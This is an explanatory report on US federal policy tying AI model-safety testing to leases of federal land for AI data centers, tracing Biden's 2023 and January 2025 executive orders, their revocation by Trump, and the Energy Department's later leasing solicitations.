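# Safety testing conditions on US AI infrastructure across the 2025 change of administration

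## Federal land, AI data centers and model testing before 2025

A testing condition is a requirement that a company let the government evaluate its AI models in return for land, computing power or some other public benefit. On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure, which told agencies to set this condition for companies that built AI data centers on federal land. President Donald Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, but his administration kept the plan to lease the land. It also kept a voluntary model testing program that is not tied to land, and expanded it in 2026.

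### AI data centers and the appeal of federal sites

*Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) defines a data center as a physical facility that houses and runs large computer systems. US data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, roughly 4.4 percent of national consumption. An AI data center is full of specialized chips that train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, through an enormous amount of arithmetic, and running the model uses those weights to answer requests. Compute is the computing power used for both. A frontier model roughly matches or surpasses the most capable models of its time, and a frontier AI data center is large enough to train or run one.

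Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site, the Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle, has a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts for the computing hardware alone. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI, a research group, bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking is less certain than the order of magnitude.

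The cost of land is a smaller obstacle to building data centers than the time construction takes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the remaining $14 billion covers buildings, electrical and mechanical equipment, labor and land. At the sites Epoch AI tracked, builders took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of capacity. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record would more than triple during a one-year delay.

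Federal land can save a developer some of that time. Many Energy Department sites already have heavy transmission lines, which the government built for Cold War uranium enrichment, national laboratories or other power-intensive work. NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land* also lists faster permits, fewer zoning fights, less local opposition, and fewer environmental hurdles on already contaminated ground. At Savannah River, a former nuclear production site in South Carolina, the department has more than 3,100 acres of developable land and expected to lease 250 to 450 of them, according to Mondaq's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-Located Power*, which also mentions grid access, water and long-distance fiber. However, a developer there has to coordinate with the nuclear cleanup.

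Not all federal land offers these advantages. On public lands, a developer needs a right-of-way, and getting one involves more environmental review and more opportunities for lawsuits. People who describe federal land as a shortcut for AI companies mostly mean sites like Savannah River.

### Why the land gives the government something to bargain with

Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) describes federal agencies that choose developers by competition and grant them access to land through long-term leases. An agency can make model testing a requirement for entering the competition, give extra credit to bidders who offer it, or write it into the lease.

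The government's bargaining power is limited because a company that dislikes the terms can build on private land. Companies will accept a testing condition only if the burden of meeting it is smaller than the time and trouble that the federal site saves them, and the condition will not apply to those that never seek a federal site. The company that owns a data center also may not be the one whose models run there. Epoch AI's data lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. A condition that bound only the builder could therefore miss the model's developer.

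The usual argument for requiring testing in exchange for a building site starts from the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI notes that the amount of compute used to train a model is a useful proxy for what the model can do. A government worried about dangerous capabilities therefore has reason to look where the compute is. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use a compute threshold to pick out models that may be risky, then apply notification duties and model evaluations to find out whether they are. Large data centers are also hard to hide, because their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. They take a year or more to build, which gives officials time to reach a developer before the model exists.

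One weakness of the argument is that compute is only a proxy, and a data center is in turn a proxy for compute. A data center's operator may split its capacity among many customers and jobs, none of them a frontier training run. A condition on infrastructure therefore needs a further rule about which models on the site must be tested. Epoch AI's projections also imply that a fixed compute threshold would apply to a growing number of models, and Heim and Koessler recommend updating thresholds and supplementing them with other measures.

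### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written directive from the President. Richards's *Executive Orders* (2021) explains that it has the force of law only if the President is using a power that comes from the Constitution or Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014) repeats a 1957 House committee's description of orders as generally governing federal officials and agencies and affecting private parties only indirectly. Biden could therefore instruct an agency to lease federal land only to companies that accepted testing, but a company would take on a duty only by signing an agreement with the agency.

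A testing condition can also be set in a regulation, a contract or a statute. An agency issues a regulation under authority from Congress, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments. The regulation binds companies directly, and the agency must usually follow a similar procedure to withdraw it. A contract, such as a lease for the use of property, binds the parties who sign it to the terms they agreed. A statute is an act of Congress, which no president can repeal alone. Congress can also write the terms of an executive order into a statute, as it did with a set of sanctions on Russia, and a later president then has to follow the statute's procedure to end them.

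Executive orders are much easier to undo. An order stays in effect after the president who issued it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone modifies or revokes it. But a new president can normally revoke it at once, without consulting Congress or the courts. Richards gives an example that, like the testing condition, used a public benefit to change what private companies did. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered that most federal contracts require the contractor to post a notice telling employees that they did not have to join a union. The policy was then reversed three times, each within weeks of a new party taking the White House. President Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, President George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and President Obama revoked that order in January 2009.

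Courts also limit the conditions a president can attach to government business. Such conditions need a legal basis and must not contradict laws Congress has enacted. When Clinton tried to stop agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced striking workers, a federal appeals court held his order invalid because it conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act.

### The 2023 AI order

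Before 2025 the main federal instrument on AI safety was Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 AI order), which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 actions for over 50 federal entities, with 27 requirements in the part on safety and security. Only a few of these concern model testing.

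The central term was "dual-use foundation model". *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, defines it as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful across many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards against such uses.

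Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming, a structured attempt to find flaws and dangerous behavior in an AI system. The Energy Department had the same 270 days to plan tools for evaluating whether a model's outputs could create nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats.

The order's strongest provision was a reporting duty. Within 90 days the Secretary of Commerce had to require companies that were developing dual-use foundation models, or meant to, to report on

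- their training activities, and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical criteria, the duty applied to any model trained using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, on machines in a single data center with fast connections between them. At that maximum speed, a cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs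 are slower and would take longer. Harris and Jaikaran cite estimates that no model had crossed the 10^26 threshold when Biden signed the order, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was just under it.

An executive order by itself binds only officials, so Biden needed another law to require companies to report. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that inherited this power, used it on January 26, 2024, to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. In September, it proposed a regulation in the Federal Register (2024) that would have turned the survey into quarterly reports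 covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months.

The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, questioned whether the act suited this purpose, since the order was driven by worries about broad societal harms, such as discrimination and job losses, but took its authority for testing and reporting from a Cold War-era defense law. The Bureau answered that arms makers and cybersecurity firms were building AI into their products, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and secure, and what adversaries might do with them. That reasoning fairly easily covers test results on weapons and hacking, but it would be harder to apply to every harm mentioned in the order's opening sections.

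The reporting provision also did not require government testing. Companies ran their own red-team tests and reported the results, but did not have to hand their models over to officials. They got nothing in return for reporting, so the duty was not a testing condition. The January 2025 infrastructure order went further on both points, but only for the much smaller group of companies that wanted federal land.

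### The testing institute, and what it means for a condition to last

On November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the 2023 AI order, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would establish the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. Its work would include evaluating the most advanced models, developing standards for testing them and providing test environments for researchers. A year later the department reported that the institute had staff and was running, alongside a consortium of about 280 members. In 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models. The institute has since changed its name twice.

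Testing is easy to confuse with security, particularly in documents about data centers. A security condition is a requirement to protect a site, its hardware and its model weights from theft or sabotage. The 2023 reporting duty covered both subjects, since companies had to describe how they guarded their weights and what their red teams had found. But a company with excellent security can still release a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen, so an administration that keeps its security conditions has not necessarily kept testing.

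A testing condition has lasted only if it still governs what developers must do after the administration that wrote it has left. This would be the case if a company had signed a lease with a testing clause and still had to submit its models under a new president or be in breach. Testing may also continue on another basis, for example because a company sees some advantage in keeping a voluntary agreement with the institute, though it can leave without penalty. Or an administration may drop testing and later adopt it again for its own reasons. Because the government ends up testing models in all three cases, checking only at the end would not show whether the original condition had lasted.

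By the start of 2025, the government had an institute that could test models, cooperation from two leading developers, and land that companies wanted. No statute required testing, so it was unclear whether promises to test would hold after the administration that had asked for them left office.

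## What the January 2025 order required of AI companies on federal land

Executive Order 14141, issued in January 2025, fills 21 pages, mostly about electricity, permits and construction. Model testing comes up in a few paragraphs of section 4, which directed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy to lease some of their departments' land to companies that would build AI data centers there. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, required the secretaries to choose the companies by competition and put ten kinds of terms in the leases. One term required tenants to cooperate with the testing institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in evaluating AI models.

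The leases were for frontier AI data centers. The order defines these as AI data centers that a company could use to develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art in either performance or the computing resources used to develop it. The 2023 AI order had relied on a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. The new definition has no number, so it would not have gone out of date as models grew. Because the definition depends on what a company could do with a data center, a tenant that only ran existing chatbots in a very large one would still have been subject to the lease terms.

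The wider term "AI data center" means a data center used "primarily" to develop or operate AI. In *Biden's Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in AI Infrastructure* (2025), a note to clients, the law firm Winston & Strawn interprets this to cover a facility where AI uses most of the servers or computing power.

### From choosing sites to running them

By February 28, 2025, each of the two secretaries had to identify at least three suitable sites, "if possible". The order lists ten characteristics of a suitable site, including suitable terrain, fast telecommunications, few restrictions on land use, and high-voltage transmission lines nearby. Each secretary then had to determine whether the law allowed a lease at each site. The Interior Department had until March 15 to find public land where developers could build clean power plants to supply the data centers.

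The competition was to open by March 31 and close within 30 days. Applicants had to submit plans for financing, construction and decommissioning, and describe the frontier training they intended to do and their proposed security measures. Officials would therefore have learned about a planned training run well before it started. The order did not require applicants to explain how they would evaluate the resulting models.

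The secretaries had until June 30 to announce the winners, who could then apply for federal permits and a lease. The order's goal was to have permits issued by the end of 2025, and the leases were to set targets of starting construction by January 1, 2026, and reaching full capacity by December 31, 2027. A company would have had no duty to cooperate in testing until it signed a lease, some months into 2025 at the earliest. All these dates fell after Biden left office, so his successor's officials would have had to choose the tenants and write the testing terms.

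Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites to Private AI Data Center Developers* (2025), another law firm's note, calls the timetable ambitious for projects that often take years to permit. It adds that the order did nothing to speed up the many non-federal permits that new transmission lines would probably need. The administration was hurrying because of the expected size of future training runs. The Associated Press report *Biden signs executive order that seeks to grow artificial intelligence infrastructure* (Parvini, 2025) quotes White House technology coordinator Tarun Chhabra, who expected leading developers to want training sites of up to five gigawatts by around 2028. That is nearly five times the capacity Epoch AI estimated for the largest site in its 2026 ranking.

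Safety had a small part in choosing the winners. The secretaries had to consider at least 16 characteristics of each applicant, including

- the safety and security measures proposed for the site, cybersecurity among them, and the applicant's ability to carry them out;
- management structures that would help ensure "sound governance" of the work;
- plans for commercializing what the company developed there, including model weights.

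None of the 16 items mentions model evaluations or a record of working with the testing institute. An agency might have given credit for such a record under safety or governance, or under a catch-all item for other national-security considerations. But applicants could not count on that, and they had little reason to offer more testing than the lease would require. The order instead provided for testing through the lease, and every tenant with a frontier AI data center was supposed to accept the same basic term.

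### The two clauses on evaluating models

The main testing condition, section 4(h)(v), required companies that owned or operated frontier AI data centers on the leased sites to sign a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of the testing institute. An MOU is a written agreement to cooperate, usually without penalties for breach. This one was to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" so that the institute could assess national-security or other significant risks.

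The clause covers any model that someone develops, acquires, modifies, runs or stores on the site or while doing work there. It has no threshold for a model's size or ability, because the word "frontier" applies only to the building. The clause would have covered a small open model that an engineer downloaded onto one of the site's servers, as well as the company's most powerful system. The institute would have had to decide which models were worth its time.

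A tenant would have had a lease with the Defense or Energy Department and a separate MOU with the Commerce Department. A company that refused to sign the MOU would have failed to meet a term of its lease. The consequences are less clear for a company that signed but then delayed, for example by giving the institute access to a model months late. Either leasing department could have also made compliance with the MOU a term of the lease, but the order did not require this.

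Section 4(h)(vii) required companies that owned or operated any AI data center on a federal site to help the government use AI for national security, military preparedness and intelligence. This included working with the government on "regularly recurring assessments" of the national-security implications of models developed on federal sites. Where procurement law allowed, they also had to commit to giving the government access to those models for national-security uses, on terms no less favorable than market rates.

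The two clauses could have led to different evaluations. The memorandum clause is about risk and names the testing institute. The national-security clause does not say which agency would do the assessing, and it treats the government partly as a customer. The White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025) says evaluations would cover both safety and security risks and a model's potential to advance national-security objectives. An assessment of a model's hacking skills, for instance, might have equally interested both officials who feared those skills and officials who wanted to use them.

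Short descriptions of the order tended to leave out these details. The White House summary mentions only models "developed on federal sites", but the memorandum clause also covers models that a company only runs or stores there. Just Security's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Executive Order on AI Infrastructure* says developers must assess their models' risks. That would resemble the reporting duty in the 2023 AI order, whereas the January 2025 order called for companies to work with the government on the evaluations.

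### A tenant with two models

Suppose a company leases land from the Energy Department and builds and runs a frontier AI data center there. The company trains model A on the site. It also uses some of the site's computers to answer customers' requests with model B, which it trained earlier at a private data center elsewhere. It trains and runs model C entirely on private land.

| Model | Does the memorandum clause, 4(h)(v), apply? | Does the national-security clause, 4(h)(vii), apply? |
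|---|---|---|
| A: trained on the federal site | Yes | Yes |
| B: trained elsewhere, run on the federal site | Yes | No |
| C: trained and run elsewhere | No | No |

Both clauses cover model A because the company developed it on the site. The memorandum clause also covers model B, which the company runs and almost certainly stores there, so the testing institute could seek to evaluate B for dangerous capabilities. But the company did not develop B on a federal site, so the national-security clause would not require it to take part in recurring assessments of B or offer the government access to it.

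The answer for B could change if the company trained B further on the site. The memorandum clause lists "developed" and "modified" separately, which suggests that modifying a model differs from developing it, but the order defines neither word, and a long enough round of further training might count as both.

A tenant could have avoided the condition by keeping its most sensitive model off federal land, as with Model C. Moving a model away later would have been less effective, because Model A would still have been developed at the site, and the order sets no date after which that stops mattering.

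The duties in the two evaluation clauses would not have fallen on a company that only rented computers from the tenant to train model A. Those duties applied to "non-Federal parties", which the order defined as private entities that had a contract with the Defense or Energy Department under the program. Such rentals were a realistic possibility, because the order allowed one company to own a data center and another to operate it, and a separate lease term required tenants to plan how they would offer spare computing power to startups and small firms.

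The tenant would then have signed an MOU covering a model that belonged to its customer, perhaps with no right to show that model to anyone. To keep its promise, it would have had to write a testing requirement into its customer contracts, which the order did not require. The order uses the term "AI developers" in some other provisions, including the one on buying chips, but, as Winston & Strawn's lawyers noted, never defines it.

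### Security, investors and hardware

The order was more specific about security conditions than about testing. Section 4(h)(iv) required tenants to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security to protect buildings, equipment, data and model weights. The Commerce Department, acting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the testing institute, was to identify the standards after consulting the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence. It was supposed to draw on guidelines written under the 2023 AI order, which Trump revoked six days after Biden signed the January 2025 order.

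The testing institute therefore had a role in security as well as testing. The same paragraph of the order also required it to evaluate the security implications of publicly available AI models that it considered globally significant. This task had little to do with leases, since the models could come from developers abroad or from companies that had never sought federal land. The institute could study these models without a testing condition because they were already public, but it could examine unreleased models only if their developers gave it access.

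Section 4(h)(vi) required tenants to report on investment from anyone involved in building, owning or operating the site's infrastructure, or in developing or using the models there, so that the government could look for national-security risks. Tenants also had to limit the involvement of any person the secretaries named on national-security grounds. The section did not require them to let anyone evaluate a model.

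Section 4(i) ordered the Defense Department to issue regulations within a year on protecting computing equipment at its frontier AI sites, and to review them at least once a year. The regulations had to include "appropriate penalties", which a tenant could have faced for guarding its chips badly. The Energy Department was to impose substantively the same requirements on its own sites, as far as the law allowed. No other part of section 4 provides for penalties, so a tenant that refused to let the institute test a model would have faced only any consequences set out in its lease or MOU.

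### What the order left undecided

The order's testing clauses provided for assessing models' risks but left open what anyone should do about the results. The order set no standard that models had to meet. If the institute had found that a model gave useful help with building a biological weapon, the clauses would not have required the company to fix the model, delay it or keep it off the market.

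They also did not say when testing should take place, so an MOU could have provided for testing before a model's release, after it, or both. Timing matters most for models with published weights, because the company cannot take back copies that others have downloaded. The order did not specify how much access evaluators would get. A test of the ordinary commercial product shows what users can do with its safeguards in place. To find out what the model could do if someone removed the safeguards, evaluators would usually need a version without them.

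Because the order left these matters to negotiation, the strength of the condition depended on officials who had not yet taken office and on agreements not yet written. There were reasonable arguments for this approach. The institute was only about a year old, and methods for testing models were changing quickly, so a detailed protocol written in January 2025 might soon have been out of date. Stricter terms might also have persuaded companies to build on private land instead.

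Those officials also had some freedom to leave testing out. The secretaries had to require the ten lease terms only "to the extent consistent with" their legal powers and with national defense, national security or the public interest. A secretary could have argued that the testing clause was against the public interest because it would drive away builders the country needed. Section 11 made the whole order subject to existing law and available funds. It also said the order created no rights enforceable against the government, so an advocacy group could not have relied on it to sue a department that leased land without a testing clause.

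AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, classifies the *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector. This is consistent with the testing condition, which would have applied to companies only through the agreements they signed. The classification does not settle whether those agreements could have legally bound a later administration.

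### Testing beside power, labor and chips

The order's clean-power requirement was exact. By the time a frontier AI data center was operating, the tenant had to have procured enough new clean generation to meet the data center's planned electricity needs. The supply had to match the data center's use hour by hour, and the grid had to be able to deliver it to the site. Nuclear, solar, wind and geothermal plants qualified, as did fossil-fuel plants that captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. An official could have checked compliance against contracts and meter readings, but there was no comparable measure for whether a company had cooperated enough in evaluating a model.

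Like the testing condition, the requirement on computer chips was vague. Developers that owned and operated frontier AI data centers had to either buy an "appropriate share" of their most advanced chips, measured by value, from factories in the United States, or carry out an approved plan to make such chips ready for use in their data centers. The secretaries would decide what share was appropriate after consulting the Commerce Department.

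Labor standards and safety testing had different legal status under the order. The White House summary lists high labor standards and prevailing wages among the lease obligations, but the order's ten lease terms do not include them. They appear in the plans that applicants had to submit and in the criteria for choosing winners, so a company could have tried to make up for a weak labor plan with strengths elsewhere in its bid. The testing requirement was stronger in that respect because it was meant to be a term of the lease itself.

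Testing was probably also one of the cheaper terms to accept. A tenant had to pay for its power supply, any new transmission lines, environmental reviews, the facility's eventual removal, and the land at market value. Staff time spent with government evaluators would have cost little by comparison, although a company might have worried more about delays or about showing an unreleased model to outsiders. Just Security's analysis warned that the requirements as a whole could favor large technology companies with the resources to comply, or discourage private investment altogether.

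Putting testing and clean power in the same order also carried a political risk. Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025) counted a dozen mentions of "clean power" in the order and noted that Trump planned to revoke similar climate measures. The Republican platform had separately promised to revoke Biden's AI policies. The new administration could therefore revoke the testing clause along with the rest of the order, even if it had no particular objection to testing.

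### Reactions in January 2025

Most of the public response was about land and energy. INCOMPAS (2025), a technology trade association, praised the plan for building AI infrastructure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed it as a way to relieve a bottleneck in data centers and power (MacKenzie, *Biden Signs Data Center Executive Order*). The group's statement does not mention model evaluations, although it works on AI policy in the public interest.

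Critics on the left objected to the building program itself. Friends of the Earth opposed the order on environmental and economic grounds in *Biden Administration's Move to Expand Data Centers for AI Will Exacerbate the Climate Crisis*. A High Country News commentary, republished in Mother Jones as *This Late-Breaking Biden Executive Order Could Further Empower the AI Oligarchy*, argued that giving technology companies access to public land set a dangerous precedent, especially because the Trump administration would decide who got to build. The same concern applies to the testing condition, which also depended on the administration's decisions about who could build.

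Lawyers and policy analysts disagreed about the order's prospects. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2025) found it detailed enough to pass for draft legislation, but expected it to have no practical effect because Trump would revoke it or his cabinet would ignore it. Gibson Dunn's lawyers thought the two administrations might find common ground on data centers. Republicans quoted in Bloomberg Government's *GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden's AI and Energy Order* (2025) also saw overlap between the order and their own goals. In the first week of his term, Trump told reporters that he would like federal land opened for data centers, according to Alabama Public Radio (2025).

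Will LaRivee (2025), a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, was one of the few commentators to discuss the testing institute. Writing shortly after Trump took office, he described working with government AI safety experts as something companies would owe in return for the opportunity to build. He argued that Trump should keep the order, partly because Trump's own 2019 order on AI had similar aims, but thought the new administration might amend it to reduce the focus on AI safety and some forms of clean energy.

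## How the 2023 and January 2025 orders were revoked

President Trump revoked Biden's two AI orders six months apart. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, he signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked the 2023 AI order. Biden had signed the infrastructure order six days earlier, and it stayed in force until Trump revoked it on July 23. The Energy Department looked for sites during those months but did not open a competition for them, so no tenant on its land had accepted the testing condition when the order ended.

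### Two orders in Trump's first week

Trump revoked the 2023 AI order along with a long list of other Biden actions. Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, which reproduces part of the US Code with its editorial notes, lists it as item (ggg), the 59th if no letters were skipped. The January 2025 infrastructure order was not on the list. It is unclear why Trump's staff left it off, but he supported its central idea of opening federal land to data centers.

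Revoking an order withdraws the president's instructions to officials, but it does not undo what they have already done. Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on January 23, 2025, therefore required his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order, including regulations. They had to identify anything that might get in the way of a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. Until they could do so, they had to grant any available exemptions.

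This standard gave the reviewers wide discretion. An official could have called model testing an obstacle to dominance because it slows companies down, or defended it on the ground of national security, which the policy also lists among its purposes. The order does not mention testing. The only agency documents it names are two White House budget office memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18, which the office had 60 days to revise. The review did not close the testing institute, which was still operating in July under a new name.

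The review did not cover the infrastructure order, because Biden had issued it separately rather than under the 2023 order. In a December 2025 order, Trump stated that he had revoked, under Executive Order 14179, his predecessor's attempt to "paralyze this industry" (White House, 2025). But Executive Order 14148 had revoked the 2023 order three days before Executive Order 14179 was issued.

### The proposed rule on large training runs

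The reporting duty in the 2023 order was easy to abandon. The Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not issued a final regulation when Biden left office. Because a proposed regulation is not binding, the new administration had no rule to repeal and could leave the proposal unfinished.

Neither Executive Order 14179 nor the July 2025 data center order mentions the proposal, so neither formally withdrew it. The AI Action Plan, published in July, is a better guide to the administration's intentions. The plan's text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), describes the 2023 order as having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and does not recommend any reports on training runs to replace those Biden had wanted. It also asks the budget office to work with agencies to repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI.

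Revoking the 2023 order ended the president's instruction that the Commerce Department demand the reports. It did not change the Defense Production Act, the law behind the proposed rule, or take away any power that Congress had given the department.

### Six months in force

The Bureau of Land Management was the first agency to act on the infrastructure order. In the last days of the Biden administration, it announced in *BLM takes steps to accelerate geothermal energy development* that developers could drill to confirm a geothermal resource on up to 20 acres of public land without a full environmental review. The bureau also proposed a similar exemption for exploration on up to 10 acres, and said that both steps supported the order's goals.

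The Bureau of Land Management approved the 10-acre exemption after the order was revoked. Its release had the same title as the earlier one but cited Trump's orders on energy production and the national energy emergency. Officials could keep the measure under a new justification because both presidents' energy policies included geothermal power.

The Department of Energy was responsible for much of the leasing program. The order had given it until February 28 to identify at least three sites and until March 31 to open a competition. On April 3, the department's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) announced 16 possible sites and a request for information from industry. An official had signed the request on March 21, so the department had its list by then, but it is unclear whether it met the February deadline.

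The Department of Energy missed the March deadline for opening a competition. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) states that it is for planning purposes only and "does not constitute a solicitation". Without a competition, the department could not announce winners by June 30 either. Trump revoked the January 2025 order before the Defense Department's regulations on protecting computing hardware were due in January 2026.

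The request for information presents the search for sites as part of Trump's policy. It cites Executive Order 14179, and its main text never mentions the infrastructure order, which was still in force and had told the department to look for sites in the first place. However, the request has a good deal in common with Biden's order:

- It aims for construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, much like the targets in Biden's lease terms.
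- It suggests that tenants might have to pay all construction and operating costs, including those of transmission providers.
- Its descriptions of two laboratory sites mention "frontier AI infrastructure" and a "frontier AI data center", both terms that Biden's order had defined.

Lawyers outside the government connected the two administrations' policies. HWG LLP's *Energy Advisory* (2025), an April 10 client note, cites both presidents' orders. Perkins Coie's *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands* calls the request "largely consistent" with Biden's order but notes that the request does not require clean energy.

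The request does not ask about model testing. Its ten categories of questions cover subjects such as cooling, nuclear power, local taxes and tribal rights. It asks whether developers would share computing power with researchers, and what difficulties they expected with cybersecurity and physical security. The question closest to evaluation is about scientific fields that need "benchmarking and support from DOE scientists", and it appears among ideas for research collaboration. The department planned to use the answers in drafting lease terms, so the omission suggests that testing was not a priority. But this is fairly weak evidence, because a request for information does not have to list every term a lease might contain.

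### The first solicitations

The Department of Energy opened its first competition for AI data centers and energy projects at Idaho National Laboratory on September 8, 2025, almost seven weeks after Trump revoked the infrastructure order. The department's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) calls it the first solicitation of its kind under Trump. The department offered land at the site and said it would judge proposals on technological readiness, financial viability and plans for obtaining permits.

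*DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, a Holland & Knight note by McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), describes the lease terms. A lease would have separate periods for development, construction and at least ten years of operation, and tenants would pay mostly in cash. Applicants could offer the government computing resources but did not have to. The note does not mention model evaluations, and neither does the account in Mondaq of this solicitation and the three that followed at other sites that fall. A law firm's summary can leave out minor terms, but a duty to show unreleased models to the government would have mattered a great deal to the firms' clients, so the solicitations probably did not include one.

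By the time Trump revoked Biden's infrastructure order in July 2025, the Department of Energy's leasing program no longer depended on it. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* traces the Idaho solicitation to orders on nuclear energy and other technologies that Trump signed on May 23, 2025. The department's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), which requested proposals for the Paducah site in Kentucky, cited three Trump orders, including the July 2025 data center order.

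### What the July order kept and dropped

The White House's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Executive Order 14318), revokes the January 2025 order in a single sentence. Section 9 requires the Interior and Energy Departments to offer companies "appropriate authorizations" to use suitable federal sites. The Defense Department must lease land on military installations by competition when its secretary considers this necessary or desirable.

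| Subject | January 2025 infrastructure order | July 2025 data center order |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Energy and Defense lease sites for data centers; Interior finds land for clean power plants | Energy, Interior and Defense all offer sites |
| Data centers covered | Those able to develop a model near the state of the art | Those that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand for AI |
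| Model testing | Tenants sign an MOU with the testing institute and take part in recurring national-security assessments | No requirement |
| Security | Standards for protecting sites, hardware and model weights; reports on investors | Only the security needs of military installations |
| Electricity | New clean supply that matches the data center's use hour by hour | No clean-power requirement; gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment can qualify for support |
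| Labor | High labor standards count in choosing winners | No requirement |
| Chips | Tenants buy a share of US-made chips or plan to use them | Chip factories can qualify for support |
| Federal money | Agencies look for loans that could help; tenants bear the costs | A new program of support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives |

The July order also affects testing by changing which data centers are covered. Applicants under the January order had to describe the frontier training they planned. The July definition is based on electricity demand and does not distinguish training a new model from running an old one, so an official can approve a project without learning whether anyone will develop a frontier model there.

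The Commerce Department has a different role in each order. Under Biden's order, the department, acting through the testing institute, would have signed the MOUs with tenants. Trump's order instead has it advise the Interior and Energy Departments on which companies should get land, and the institute has no role.

The July order also offers companies more than Biden's did. The Commerce Department must start an initiative to provide financial support for large data centers and the factories and power equipment they depend on. Agencies must also look for ways to exempt such projects from full environmental review. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, the order presumes that the aid alone does not make the project subject to review under the National Environmental Policy Act. The order does not ask for testing in return for this money, although the administration could have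 included such a condition, as Biden did for land.

The order that revoked the January 2025 order does not forbid testing terms. It leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so an official could still try to negotiate a testing clause in a lease. But officials were no longer instructed to ask for one, and the new president wanted data centers built with fewer federal burdens.

### The reason the White House gave

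The White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), gives one reason for the revocation. It says Biden's order would have burdened data centers on federal land with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements". It does not mention model testing.

The part about climate is fair, since Biden's order devoted far more space to clean power than to testing. The DEI requirements are harder to find. In the Federal Register text, section 4 of the order, which sets the terms for federal sites, uses the word "diversity" once, in reference to the geology of geothermal zones. The White House may have meant the provisions on labor standards, tribal consultation or help for small firms, but it did not explain in the fact sheet.

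At least one legal summary repeated its description. Mayer Brown's *Federal Action to Fuel Data Center Boom* (2025), published a month later, describes the revoked order only by its diversity and climate requirements. A company relying on this note would not have learned that the order also contained a testing condition.

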